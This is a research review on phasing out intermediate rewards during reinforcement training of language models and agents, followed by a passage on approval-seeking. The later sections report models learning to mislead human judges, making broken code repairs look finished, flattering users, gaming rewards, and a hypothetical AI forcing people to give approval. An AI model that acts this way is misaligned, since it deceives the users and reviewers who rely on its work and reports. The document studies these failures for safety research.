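To measure the effect of withdrawing an intermediate reward, an experiment has to compare three groups of training runs: one that never gets the reward, one that keeps it to the end, and one that has it withdrawn. Few experiments include all three. Researchers need the group that keeps the reward to tell whether a gain came from withdrawing it or from having had it at all, and they need the group that never gets it to tell whether the reward was necessary in the first place.

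### Bonuses that shrink with time

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, trained models on mathematics problems with a method called ICPO. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. It also makes one with a worked example of another problem in its prompt, and if that answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight. In one version of the method, the replacement earns a bonus on top of the usual 1 for a correct answer:

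reward = 1 + α(1 − t/T).

With α = 1 and T = 400, the answer earns a reward of 2 at the start, 1.5 at step 200 and 1 at the end. The bonus is meant to make the model imitate expert-like solutions early on without becoming dependent on them. Only correct answers can earn the bonus, so it rewards how the model reaches a correct answer, not partial progress towards one.

The table shows average scores, in per cent, on mathematics tests and on tests of other subjects:

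| Model and test | Ordinary training | Worked examples, no bonus | Worked examples, shrinking bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 48.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, other subjects | 59.0 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 63.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, other subjects | 72.9 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

The bonus lowered scores in mathematics by about a point and raised them elsewhere by one to three points. With a third model, it made almost no difference in mathematics (53.4 against 53.2). No run used a constant bonus, so the experiment doesn't establish whether shrinking it helped.

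The bonus may not have faded as planned, because ICPO uses group-relative scoring, which divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If all eight answers are correct and one has a bonus, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.0025. On problems the model has mastered, the bonus therefore has its full effect until it reaches zero. Its effect does fade in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. If four of eight answers are correct, the advantage of the correct answer with the bonus falls from about +2 at the start to +1 at the end.

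He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, kept the weight high for much longer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search documents for answers that combine several facts. The outcome reward measured how closely its answer matched the correct one. Three intermediate rewards covered finding enough information, reasoning well, and correcting a wrong first answer. Another language model scored the first two. All three shared the weight

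w = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 0.9T)/10)).

In a run of 500 steps, w stays above 0.99 until about step 400, passes one half at step 450 and ends below 0.01. (The paper's pseudocode prints a different formula, under which the weight would start near zero and rise, but the text and the plotted curve agree on this one.)

He and colleagues compared this late drop with constant weights, a straight-line decline and another early reduction. The late drop came first or second on all four test sets. Constant weights gave fairly steady results but not the best. The straight-line decline, which began at the first step, did worst, with an average loss of 2.35 percentage points in exactly correct answers. The researchers think it removed the intermediate rewards too early.

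Training on outcomes alone gave 33.8% exactly correct answers on average, compared with 39.3% for the full method. But the full method also changed which questions the model trained on and how much each one counted, so the intermediate rewards may not explain the whole difference.

A timetable can also reduce penalties. *Self-Credit* (2026) starts with a strong penalty for repeated failed searches and weakens it over training, so that the model explores more later.

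### Credit for constraints, then categories, then the whole plan

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, did compare all three groups. Their models planned trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan had to satisfy common-sense constraints, such as not taking two journeys at once, and the constraints in the user's request, such as travel dates. The reward was

r = valid format × (λ₁ × share of common-sense constraints met + λ₂ × share of user constraints met + λ₃ × all common-sense constraints met + λ₄ × all user constraints met + λ₅ × everything met).

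The format term and the last three terms in the brackets are each 1 or 0. By changing the λ weights, the researchers moved from credit for single constraints to credit for whole categories, and then to credit for the final pass alone. Suppose there are eight common-sense constraints, and a plan meets seven of them and everything the user asked for:

| Stage | λ₁ to λ₅ | Reward for this plan | Reward for a perfect plan |
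|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single constraints | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.875 | 5 |
| 2. Whole categories | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Final pass | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

A perfect plan earns the most reward at every stage, so in principle the partial credit never has to end. But a model that can't yet write perfect plans reliably might earn more at stage 1 by always writing nearly right plans than by occasionally writing a perfect one.

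Zhu and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 180 travel requests for 500 steps, with five runs for each reward. The staged runs changed rewards at fixed points, which were steps 100 and 400 for the smaller model and steps 50 and 400 for the larger one. The table gives the percentage of test plans that met every constraint, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
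|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Partial credit never given (stage 3 throughout) | 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Partial credit kept (stage 1 throughout) | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Partial credit withdrawn in stages | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

The smaller model needed partial credit, since all five of its runs collapsed without it. Its average was lower when the credit ended than when it continued, although the two intervals overlap. For the larger model, the differences were not significant.

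The smaller model may have lost its credit for single constraints too soon. It moved to stage 2 at step 100 whether or not it was ready, and of the five other runs that used stage 2 from the beginning, three collapsed and the average was only 13.3%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this timetable than against withdrawal in general, since no run delayed the switch until the model had reached a given success rate.

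The highest scores in the study, 56.4% for the smaller model and 56.9% for the larger one, came from longer training with stage 1 credit throughout. Zhu and colleagues didn't train the staged or outcome-only versions for that long, so those versions might have caught up with more training.

### A weight that follows the learner's success

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, tied the weight to competence. Their method, LaGEA, trains simulated robot arms to do things like opening drawers and pushing objects. After each attempt, a model that can interpret images writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong. The software turns this into a shaping reward for moving towards the goal and for following the diagnosis. Like potential-based credit, it pays for changes in a measure of progress. It applies only where the task's own reward signals failure, with the weight

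w = w_min + (w_max − w_min)(1 − P).

P, the estimate of competence, is the larger of the recent success rate and the square of the share of steps that moved towards the goal.

Suppose the weight w falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the success rate P rises from 0 to 100%. At a success rate of 50%, the weight is 0.3. The weight never reaches zero, but a robot that always succeeds receives no shaping reward, because that reward applies only to failures. If the robot starts failing again, the reward comes back without anyone having to notice.

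The second number in P could make the weight fall too early. If 80% of a robot's steps move it towards the goal but it never finishes, P is 0.64 and the weight has already fallen to about 0.24. The method would then be withdrawing help from a robot that has learned only to approach the goal. A coding model that always writes good plans but never fixes a bug would lose its credit in the same way. When deciding whether to end approval for partial progress, developers should measure competence by finished work alone.

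LaGEA succeeded in 80% of attempts on ten tasks with fixed goals, compared with 37% for a standard algorithm that learned only from final success. With goals in random places, LaGEA succeeded in 70.4% of attempts and the standard algorithm in 49.8%. An earlier method that also used an image-and-language model for shaping, but without the written diagnoses, reached 76% with fixed goals and 64.6% with random ones. No method ever succeeded on the fixed-goal versions of two tasks, inserting a peg and picking up and placing an object.

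These comparisons show that the full method works better than no shaping, but they don't isolate the effect of the falling weight. On a few tasks, the researchers also separately removed the adaptive weight and each of the two parts of the shaping reward. The full method scored 19% higher than the best of these reduced versions, so the adaptive weight seems to have helped on those tasks.

### Keeping final performance above a floor

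A success rate can rise while the intermediate reward is holding it below what it could be. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore made the weight depend on a comparison between two policies. Their algorithm, HEPO, trains a main policy on both rewards and a second policy on the intermediate reward alone. The main policy must do at least as well as the second at the actual task. Its reward is

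(1 + α) × outcome reward + intermediate reward,

and after each round of training the algorithm updates α:

new α = α − η × (main policy's task performance − second policy's task performance).

The number η sets how fast α changes, and α can't go below zero. Suppose η is 5, and the main policy fixes 20% of bugs while the second fixes 30%. Then α rises from 0 to 0.5, and each fix counts for 1.5 instead of 1. If α reaches 4, a fix counts for 5 and a plan for 0.2, which has the same effect as keeping the fix at 1 and cutting the reward for the plan to 0.04. When the main policy fixes more bugs than the second, α falls and the intermediate reward again counts for more relative to a fix. Each policy makes half the attempts and they share the data, so the method needs no extra attempts. However, it needs a second policy, which takes substantial computing resources if both are large language models.

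An earlier algorithm, EIPO, requires the main policy to beat one trained on the outcome alone, which directly tests whether the intermediate reward does harm. But when a coding model fixes only one bug in 200, a policy trained on outcomes alone may learn nothing, so almost any intermediate reward would pass the test. HEPO's comparison is harder to pass at that stage, but it shows only that the model does better than one rewarded for plans and reproductions.

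Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, none of which involved a language model. They compared it with training on the intermediate reward, the outcome reward and a mixture of both. HEPO outperformed standard training on intermediate rewards that experts had carefully designed. When non-experts designed the rewards, standard training often failed, but HEPO could match the performance achieved with expert designs.

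They also report that methods proven to leave the best policy unchanged, including potential-based credit, often did worse than training on the intermediate reward alone. The proofs concern the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of it. Developers who choose potential-based credit so that they never have to withdraw it should still check that it helps.

### Retiring criteria and problems

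The intermediate steps in a long answer may be separate qualities rather than stages. Developers often score these answers with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points. Once every answer meets a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer guides learning.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained a second model to write new rubrics as the first one improved. A quarter of its reward was for the spread of the scores S that a rubric gave to M answers:

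spread = √((1/M) × Σ(Sᵢ − average S)²).

Suppose all four answers to a medical question name the right drug, but only two mention a dangerous side effect. Scores from a rubric that checks only for the drug have a spread of 0, and scores from one that checks only for the side effect have a spread of 0.5. The rubric writer is rewarded for a wider spread, so it learns to drop the drug criterion, and it can earn reward by restoring it if some answers start naming the wrong drug. It was also rewarded for varied criteria, for similarity to a reference rubric, and for rubrics that helped the first model revise its answers.

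The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on the hard part of HealthBench, a set of medical questions that it trained for, and on two tests that it didn't:

| Training | HealthBench | Other medical questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Changing rubrics, tied to the reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
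| Changing rubrics, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

For an 8-billion-parameter model, changing rubrics beat fixed ones on HealthBench by a smaller margin, 42.3 to 38.3. When the researchers stopped training the rubric writer, the results fell between those for fixed and changing rubrics, so updating the criteria helped.

The last row of the table shows the risk of training without a reference rubric. The model improved on the test it had trained for but got much worse on the other two. A criterion can separate answers without being important, as length would often do very well. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the same AI judge scored the answers in training and in testing, which may have inflated the results.

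Their method also replaces old criteria with harder ones, so it raises the standard as well as ending approval for what the model already does. They did not test deleting criteria without replacing them. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different method with nearly the same name, permanently keeps its original criteria and adds new ones. It describes an earlier system, DR-Tulu, that removes criteria once they become uninformative, which is closer to simply retiring them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compared its own changing rubrics with several static ones and with a method that alternated between training the model and the rubric every 50 steps. The paper's own method had the highest average score over eight tests, 73.0.

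Developers can also remove whole problems from training, as He and colleagues did with questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Without this filter, their training collapsed late in the run, and the average share of exactly correct answers fell from 39.3% to 16.4%. They attribute the collapse to noisy updates from groups of answers that were all equally good or bad.

But their plain outcome-only training had no filter either, and it still reached 33.8%. The intermediate rewards may have made the problem worse. When all the answers in a group are correct, only the intermediate rewards differ, so the model trains on those alone. If so, developers who keep partial credit have a particular reason to drop questions the model always solves.

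Dropping the problems a model always fails is riskier. If a coding model fixes one bug in 200, this would remove nearly every bug from its training, along with the attempts where it needs partial credit to start learning.

### When outcome reward is enough

The larger travel-planning model learned well without any partial credit, even though it started with a success rate of only 0.6%. At that rate, fewer than 5% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The coding model that fixes one bug in 200 starts at a similar rate, so its developers shouldn't assume that it needs intermediate rewards. It still might, because the model in *What Broke & Why* gained no new ability to fix bugs from outcome reward alone. A short trial run on outcomes alone would be a better guide to whether the coding model needs intermediate rewards than its starting success rate.

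Intermediate rewards can also do harm, and an incomplete set of them can be worse than none. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, concludes that outcome rewards can outperform process reward models in this kind of training, partly because noisy scores for steps invite severe gaming. When He and colleagues retrained several existing search methods on the same data, one that rewarded only the answer beat two that also rewarded the correct format, by averages of 4.6 and 5.1 percentage points. Their own method gave about 31% exactly correct answers, less than plain outcome training, when they left out either the reward for sufficient information or the one for correcting mistakes.

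Other experiments support keeping some intermediate reward, at least throughout the training run. *OASES* (2026) trained search models with different constant weights on the intermediate reward, and every positive weight did better than zero. The best weight was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. *SCRIBE* (2026) divided the reward between process and outcome for a 4-billion-parameter model that used tools. A process share of 0.3 gave 95.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 92.1% for 0.1 and 82.7% for 0.7. *SCRIBE* did not test a process share of zero.

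In *OASES*, the best weight on intermediate rewards was smaller for the larger model, which fits the idea that a more capable learner needs less intermediate reward. However, *OASES* compares two models, not one model at two points in training. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) comes closer because it followed the same kind of model over time. A larger weight on single steps sped up early learning but slightly worsened final performance. That is a good argument for starting with a high weight and reducing it later, but the test used only constant weights.

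### Very little of this evidence concerns human approval

The table compares the experiments on withdrawal by the groups they included and by the source of the intermediate score:

| Experiment | A group that kept the reward | A group that never had it | Source of the intermediate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes | Automatic check of the answer |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but with other differences | Mostly a language model |
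| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Automatic checks of constraints |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | On a few tasks | Yes, but with other differences | A model that interprets images |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Formulas that people wrote in advance |
| Ding and colleagues | Fixed rubrics | Only the model before rubric training | A language model with rubrics |

None of these experiments had people judge the learner's attempts during training. Knox and Stone phased out reward from live human trainers, but in small simulated control tasks. It is therefore still unclear how best to phase out people's approval of a language model's partial work. Planner-R1, the only language-model experiment with a clean comparison of all three groups, found no significant benefit from withdrawing intermediate rewards.

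Human approval would be harder to phase out on schedule than automatic scores, because people tend to give less credit for the same step as the learner improves, while the credit from an automatic check stays the same. Suppose reviewers' average mark for a plan drifts down from 0.2 to 0.12, and the developers also halve its weight. The reward for the plan falls to 0.06, less than a third of its original value, although the developers meant only to halve it. Developers can avoid this by asking reviewers to mark against fixed written examples and letting only the software reduce the reward.

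### A timetable for the coding model

In the bug-repair case, the developers first run a short trial with the reward for fixes alone. If the model learns, they leave out the 0.2 rewards for reproducing the bug and for planning. If it doesn't, they add those rewards and make their removal depend on the model's competence.

They measure competence every 100 training steps by having the model attempt 400 bugs that it never trains on, and counting only the repairs that pass every test. Because their algorithm uses group-relative scoring, shrinking the small rewards would hardly weaken them in groups without a fix. The developers therefore leave both at 0.2 but give them on fewer bugs, chosen at random. On any one bug, either all eight attempts can earn partial credit or none can:

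| Success on the 400 test bugs | Training bugs with partial credit | Groups of eight with both fixes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All | 4% when the success rate is 0.5% |
| 5% to 20% | Half | 34% when it is 5% |
| 20% to 40% | A quarter | 83% when it is 20% |
| Above 40% | None | 98% when it is 40% |

The thresholds are based on the last column. The model can learn from the reward for fixes only when a group contains both fixes and failures, and such groups become common as the success rate rises. The percentages assume all bugs are equally hard. Real bugs vary in difficulty, so mixed groups would be rarer and the developers might need higher thresholds. No experiment has tested these particular numbers.

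Before each reduction, the developers save a copy of the model. Suppose its success rate reaches 22% and they cut partial credit from half of the bugs to a quarter. A hundred steps later the success rate is 14%. With 400 test bugs, chance alone would usually account for a change of no more than about 5 points, so the fall is probably real. What they do next depends on whether the model still takes the steps that lost credit:

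- If it used to reproduce the bug in 90% of attempts and now does so in 55%, the reduction probably came too early. They go back to the saved copy, restore partial credit on half of the bugs, and wait for a success rate of 30% before trying again. Skinner gave similar advice for a dog that stops facing the cupboard.
- If it reproduces bugs and plans as well as before, restoring the credit is unlikely to help. They look for another cause, such as unstable training or a batch of unusually hard bugs.

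If they have the resources to train two copies for a while, the developers also continue training the saved copy for the same 100 steps without the reduction. This gives them their own comparison between keeping the credit and withdrawing it. If the saved copy also falls to 14%, the reduction didn't cause the drop. If it climbs to 25%, the reduction lowered the result by about 11 points.

If a second attempt at the same reduction also fails, developers can keep partial credit at its current level, since the smaller travel-planning model did best with partial credit throughout training. They should keep checking that the plans that earn credit still lead to repairs.

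## Whether withdrawing approval stops a model from seeking it

We can't be sure from good plans whether the coding model has learned to fix bugs or to please reviewers, because on most bugs both lead to the same actions. Approval-seeking is behaviour aimed at winning a good judgement, whether or not the task is done well. It becomes visible only when pleasing the reviewer and doing the task require different actions, for example when the model can't fix a bug but could make a broken repair look finished.

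Ending approval for partial progress might seem to cure this. The argument has four steps:

1. Approval for visible progress goes both to a model that does the task and to one that only appears to.
2. When that approval ends, reward depends on the result.
3. Wherever appearance and result differ, doing the task now earns more.
4. Training therefore strengthens doing the task and weakens keeping up appearances.

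The argument's starting point is sound, because reviewers who judge plans by reading them will approve some useless ones. The rest of the argument fails if people who can be misled also judge the result, if plans in training usually work about as well as they look, or if the model learned to please people from something other than this approval.

### When people also judge the result

Suppose reviewers read each finished repair and approve 90% of those that work. The table compares two invented versions of the coding model. One puts all its effort into the repair, and the other puts some of it into making the repair look right.

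| Where the effort goes | Repairs that work | Broken repairs that reviewers approve | All repairs that reviewers approve | All repairs that pass a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the repair | 60% | 20% | 62% | 60% |
| Partly on appearance | 50% | 60% | 75% | 50% |

If the developers stop giving approval for plans but keep these reviewers to judge the finished repair, training will favour the model that fixes fewer bugs. If perfect tests judge the repair instead, training will favour the model that fixes more. Real tests fall between the two, because a broken repair can pass a test that doesn't cover the fault.

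Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this problem with human judges. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, though nobody had tried to train the models to mislead. Judges with more time might have caught more errors, but reviewers in ordinary training are often hurried too.

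### Where flattery comes from

Most of the evidence on approval-seeking concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Researchers measure only what the model says, so sycophancy could be a habit rather than an attempt to win approval.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. This suggests that extra approval from users can increase sycophancy. The case doesn't show whether withdrawing that approval would reduce it, because OpenAI returned to an earlier version of the model and published no results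 from removing the ratings and continuing training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that training on a reward model, if it changes the trained model only slightly, increases agreement with false claims when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. To measure how often that happens, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

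The formula for training with a drift penalty shows how far ending this advantage could help. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a false claim 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. Agreeing answers score 0.1 higher than correcting ones, and the penalty has a strength of 0.1. The table shows where training leads:

| Score for agreeing, compared with correcting | Odds of agreeing | How often the model agrees |
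|---|---|---|
| 0.1 higher | 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68 | 40% |
| Equal | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 lower | 0.25 × e⁻² = 0.034 | 3% |

Removing the advantage returns the model to its starting level of 20%, but no lower. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from increasing agreement, which would have the same result. To get below the starting level, developers have to penalise agreement with false claims.

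A model can already be highly sycophantic before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models at every stage of their training. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training in which developers train a model on example instructions with suitable answers, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training on all three tests. Preference training increased the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Human approval may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, because larger models wrote many of the examples, and those models had probably been through preference training.

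People's preferences also favour flattery less than the usual explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to check whether the answers people preferred were more agreeable, and whether agreement was appropriate. In one large collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 points in a second collection and only 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in the second collection, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like better, but 2.3 points against agreement in the third, which sampled people from five countries to study differences in values. So developers can reduce the pressure towards flattery by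 changing whom they ask and how, without ending approval.

"Sycophancy" may also cover two behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. When a question came with a claim about the answer, the claim had some influence even on models trained only to predict text, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But those models seldom dropped a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often. When the user named a wrong answer instead, these versions switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

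Yao and colleagues also show how counting changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than its own answer's lead over the user's. If a claim takes 2 points off that lead, a model with a lead of 1 will switch and a model with a lead of 4 won't, although the claim moved both equally. Further training increased these leads by a factor of about 2 to 20. Developers who see fewer changed answers after ending approval should therefore check whether the model has become less deferential or only more confident.

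### What happened after preference training ended

No published experiment appears to have varied when human approval ended and then measured how much the model sought it. The nearest evidence comes from two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their developers first trained them on preferences between answers, then stopped and rewarded them for results that software can check. If ending approval weakened sycophancy, the scores should have fallen in that last stage. These are the scores from Yang and colleagues, in per cent:

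| Test | OLMo 3, before and after the last stage | Tülu 3, before and after the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

Only one of the six scores fell, and only by about a point. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different test, in which OLMo 3 was asked factual questions it could answer and then told it was wrong. The model gave in to 12% of these challenges before preference training and 32% afterwards, and the rate stayed about the same through the last stage of training.

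Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training than Yang and colleagues did for the same model. In Yang and colleagues' test of abandoned answers, the score rose by only 3.3 points, but it started above 60%, which left less room for an increase. In both studies, the behaviour survived the last stage.

This evidence has two weaknesses. No copy of either model stayed on preference training for comparison, so sycophancy might have risen even more without the change. Most of the preferences also did not come from people. For half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers simply treated a large model's answers as better than a small model's.

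The persistence still makes sense, because a checkable mathematics problem rarely includes a user who objects to the right answer, so flattery neither raises nor lowers reward. The coding model could likewise keep opening its reports with a compliment until doing so lowers its reward, just as it may keep writing plans that are no longer rewarded.

Blank and colleagues also trained on the same pairs of answers with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers counted as better. OLMo 3 then gave in only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels. Few developers would want a model that imitates the weaker answers, but the result shows that training against the behaviour can nearly eliminate it.

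Withdrawing approval from only the offending examples didn't work, because none were obvious. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded a model for giving in. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had linked to giving in had little effect. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one when challenged, and this difference seems to be weakly reflected across the whole dataset.

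Released models provide another test of withdrawal. Their parameters are normally fixed, so approval has ended completely, yet they still flatter people. In *steve2152's shortform*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that a model in use gets no reward, apart perhaps from occasional ratings. He was objecting to calling every lie by OpenAI's o3 model "reward hacking" when nobody outside the company knew whether lying had earned reward in training. The text that released models read can even increase their flattery. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

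### Reward as selection or as a goal

Rewarding a model with approval may not make it want approval, although the term "approval-seeking" suggests that it does. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not involve any representation of reward. A model rewarded for good plans may therefore learn only a tendency to write good plans.

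A related argument is that models don't "get" reward in the first place. On this view, training is like breeding from the dogs that sit on command. After enough generations the breeder has an obedient dog, but no dog ever received a biscuit. Critics reply that a breeder can succeed without knowing how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas a training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the chance of a rewarded answer. The critics are right about this difference, but the calculation doesn't give the model anything like a biscuit, so the main argument still holds.

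A more serious reply is that selection can itself produce a model that pursues approval. Suppose the coding model sometimes begins its reasoning by asking what the reviewer will look for, and those attempts earn higher marks. The update will strengthen that line of reasoning as it would any other. Turner's argument allows for this outcome but denies that it is the default. Whether it has happened makes a difference to what withdrawal can do:

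| What training has produced | Likely effect of ending approval for plans |
|---|---|
| A habit of writing plans that reviewers like | The habit stays unless it costs reward |
| Reasoning about how to please whoever is judging | The model applies it to the judgements that remain, such as the final review |
| Reasoning about how to fix the bug | Little change, if the plans were useful |

Only the middle row is approval-seeking in the full sense, and there the withdrawal mostly redirects it.

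Anthropic's *persona selection model* offers another account, in which training also teaches a model what kind of character its assistant is. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to behave maliciously in other ways. When the developers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the other malicious behavior did not appear, presumably because following a request is little evidence of character. By the same reasoning, approval for hollow plans could teach a model that its assistant is a bluffer, and ending the approval later wouldn't undo that lesson.

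All this weakens the comparison with a dog that expects a treat. According to *a primer on operant conditioning*, written by a neuroscientist who trains rats and mice, the method works only if the animal wants the outcome and connects it with its own action. A dog wants food before anyone trains it. If its owner stops giving treats for sitting, it learns that sitting no longer brings food, but it still wants food and will beg from someone else. So even if a model wanted approval the way a dog wants food, the comparison would give no reason to expect the model to stop wanting approval once it was withdrawn. An ordinary language model in training doesn't even have the dog's expectation, because the update happens outside anything it reads.

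### Whether people lose interest when rewards end

Promising people a reward for something they already enjoy can make them do it less once the reward is no longer offered. In 1973 the American psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate to some nursery-school children who already liked drawing. A week or two later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with about 17% for children who had never had a reward and about 18% for those who had received one as a surprise. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, because the children seem to have concluded that they were drawing for the certificate.

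Researchers have argued ever since about how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and found no overall harm from rewards. Interest fell only when people expected a tangible reward just for doing the task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed in dull tasks, which leave little interest to lose. They found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting tasks by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko answered in 2001 that rewards increased interest in dull tasks and did little harm when tied to how well people performed.

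Both sides found that praise, the reward closest to approval, tended to increase people's later interest. However, Deci and colleagues found no benefit for children and warned that praise can backfire when people feel pressured by it. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that approval for partial progress will reduce a learner's interest once the approval ends.

A language model might not show the overjustification effect, which means ending up less inclined to do something than before the rewards began. In the simple calculation with a drift penalty, a model that loses its reward returns to its starting level but does not fall below it. Nobody appears to have checked whether large models do the same.

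### Advice to keep reinforcing, and advice to stop updating

The neuroscientist who wrote the primer also applied animal training to AI in *Alignment Fine-Tuning*. The post mentions attending an alignment workshop in San Diego and the NeurIPS conference that year, which probably dates it to December 2025. It proposes that developers should:

- start human-feedback training as soon as a model shows any recognisably good or bad behaviour, because young animals learn more reliably than adults
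- mark the point in a model's reasoning where it went wrong, as a click marks a movement
- let the model try again from just before the mistake, and reward a better attempt
- train in many different settings, with and without reward, so that good behaviour doesn't depend on accidental cues
- contrast similar situations that call for different responses
- continue alignment training after release, so that good behaviour doesn't fade.

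The post reports no tests of these ideas. Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began, which gives some indirect support for starting early. The reason given for starting early, the flexibility of young brains, may have no counterpart in a language model.

The post says that to get a dog to obey without treats, the trainer should train well past the point of success and gradually wean it off them. It also says to keep reinforcing the behaviour now and then in real life, because a puppy taught not to jump on visitors will start again if nobody at home enforces the rule. Although the two pieces of advice seem to conflict, a dog's owner can follow both by making rewards rare without ever ending them.

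For a released model with fixed parameters, occasional reinforcement has nothing to prevent. The neuroscientist had at first assumed that such models went on learning from each user's feedback, and corrected the post after readers objected. For models that do learn after release, the post suggests dividing each parameter into three parts:

parameter = fixed part + fast part + slow part.

The fast part would respond quickly to a user's feedback and soon fade to zero. The slow part would change and fade gradually, and the fixed part would never change. The effect of approval from one user who enjoys flattery would then wear off, unless the user kept giving approval long enough to shift the slow part.

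In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) worries about the opposite problem, too much reinforcement. The paper considers a hypothetical brain-like AI in which one process learns how the world works and another adjusts the AI's desires to fit its reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback might eventually force people to give such feedback. An obvious precaution is to stop updating the AI's desires before they fit the reward too closely.

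He thinks stopping after a set time is too crude, because the wrong lesson may be learned first. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people", since a person who notices the deception gets visibly annoyed. If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong lesson. The same objection applies to ending approval early for a coding model that learned to impress reviewers before it learned to fix anything.

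Byrnes finds selective pauses more promising. He suggests that people's compassion works this way, because it updates only when other people are present, so people don't unlearn it when nobody is watching. The developers of the coding model could do something comparable by counting reviewers' marks only on bugs where tests can confirm the repair. But with pauses, a system may fix on whatever it happened to learn first, or misapply an idea such as "helpfulness" in situations unlike any it has met. Byrnes offers no solution, and his argument concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built.

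The two proposals also differ from ending approval for partial progress while training continues, because halting updates preserves whatever the model has learned, good or bad. If training continues without that approval, the remaining rewards can still change what the model has learned, which helps only if they are better than the one removed.

### When a model can tell that someone is grading it

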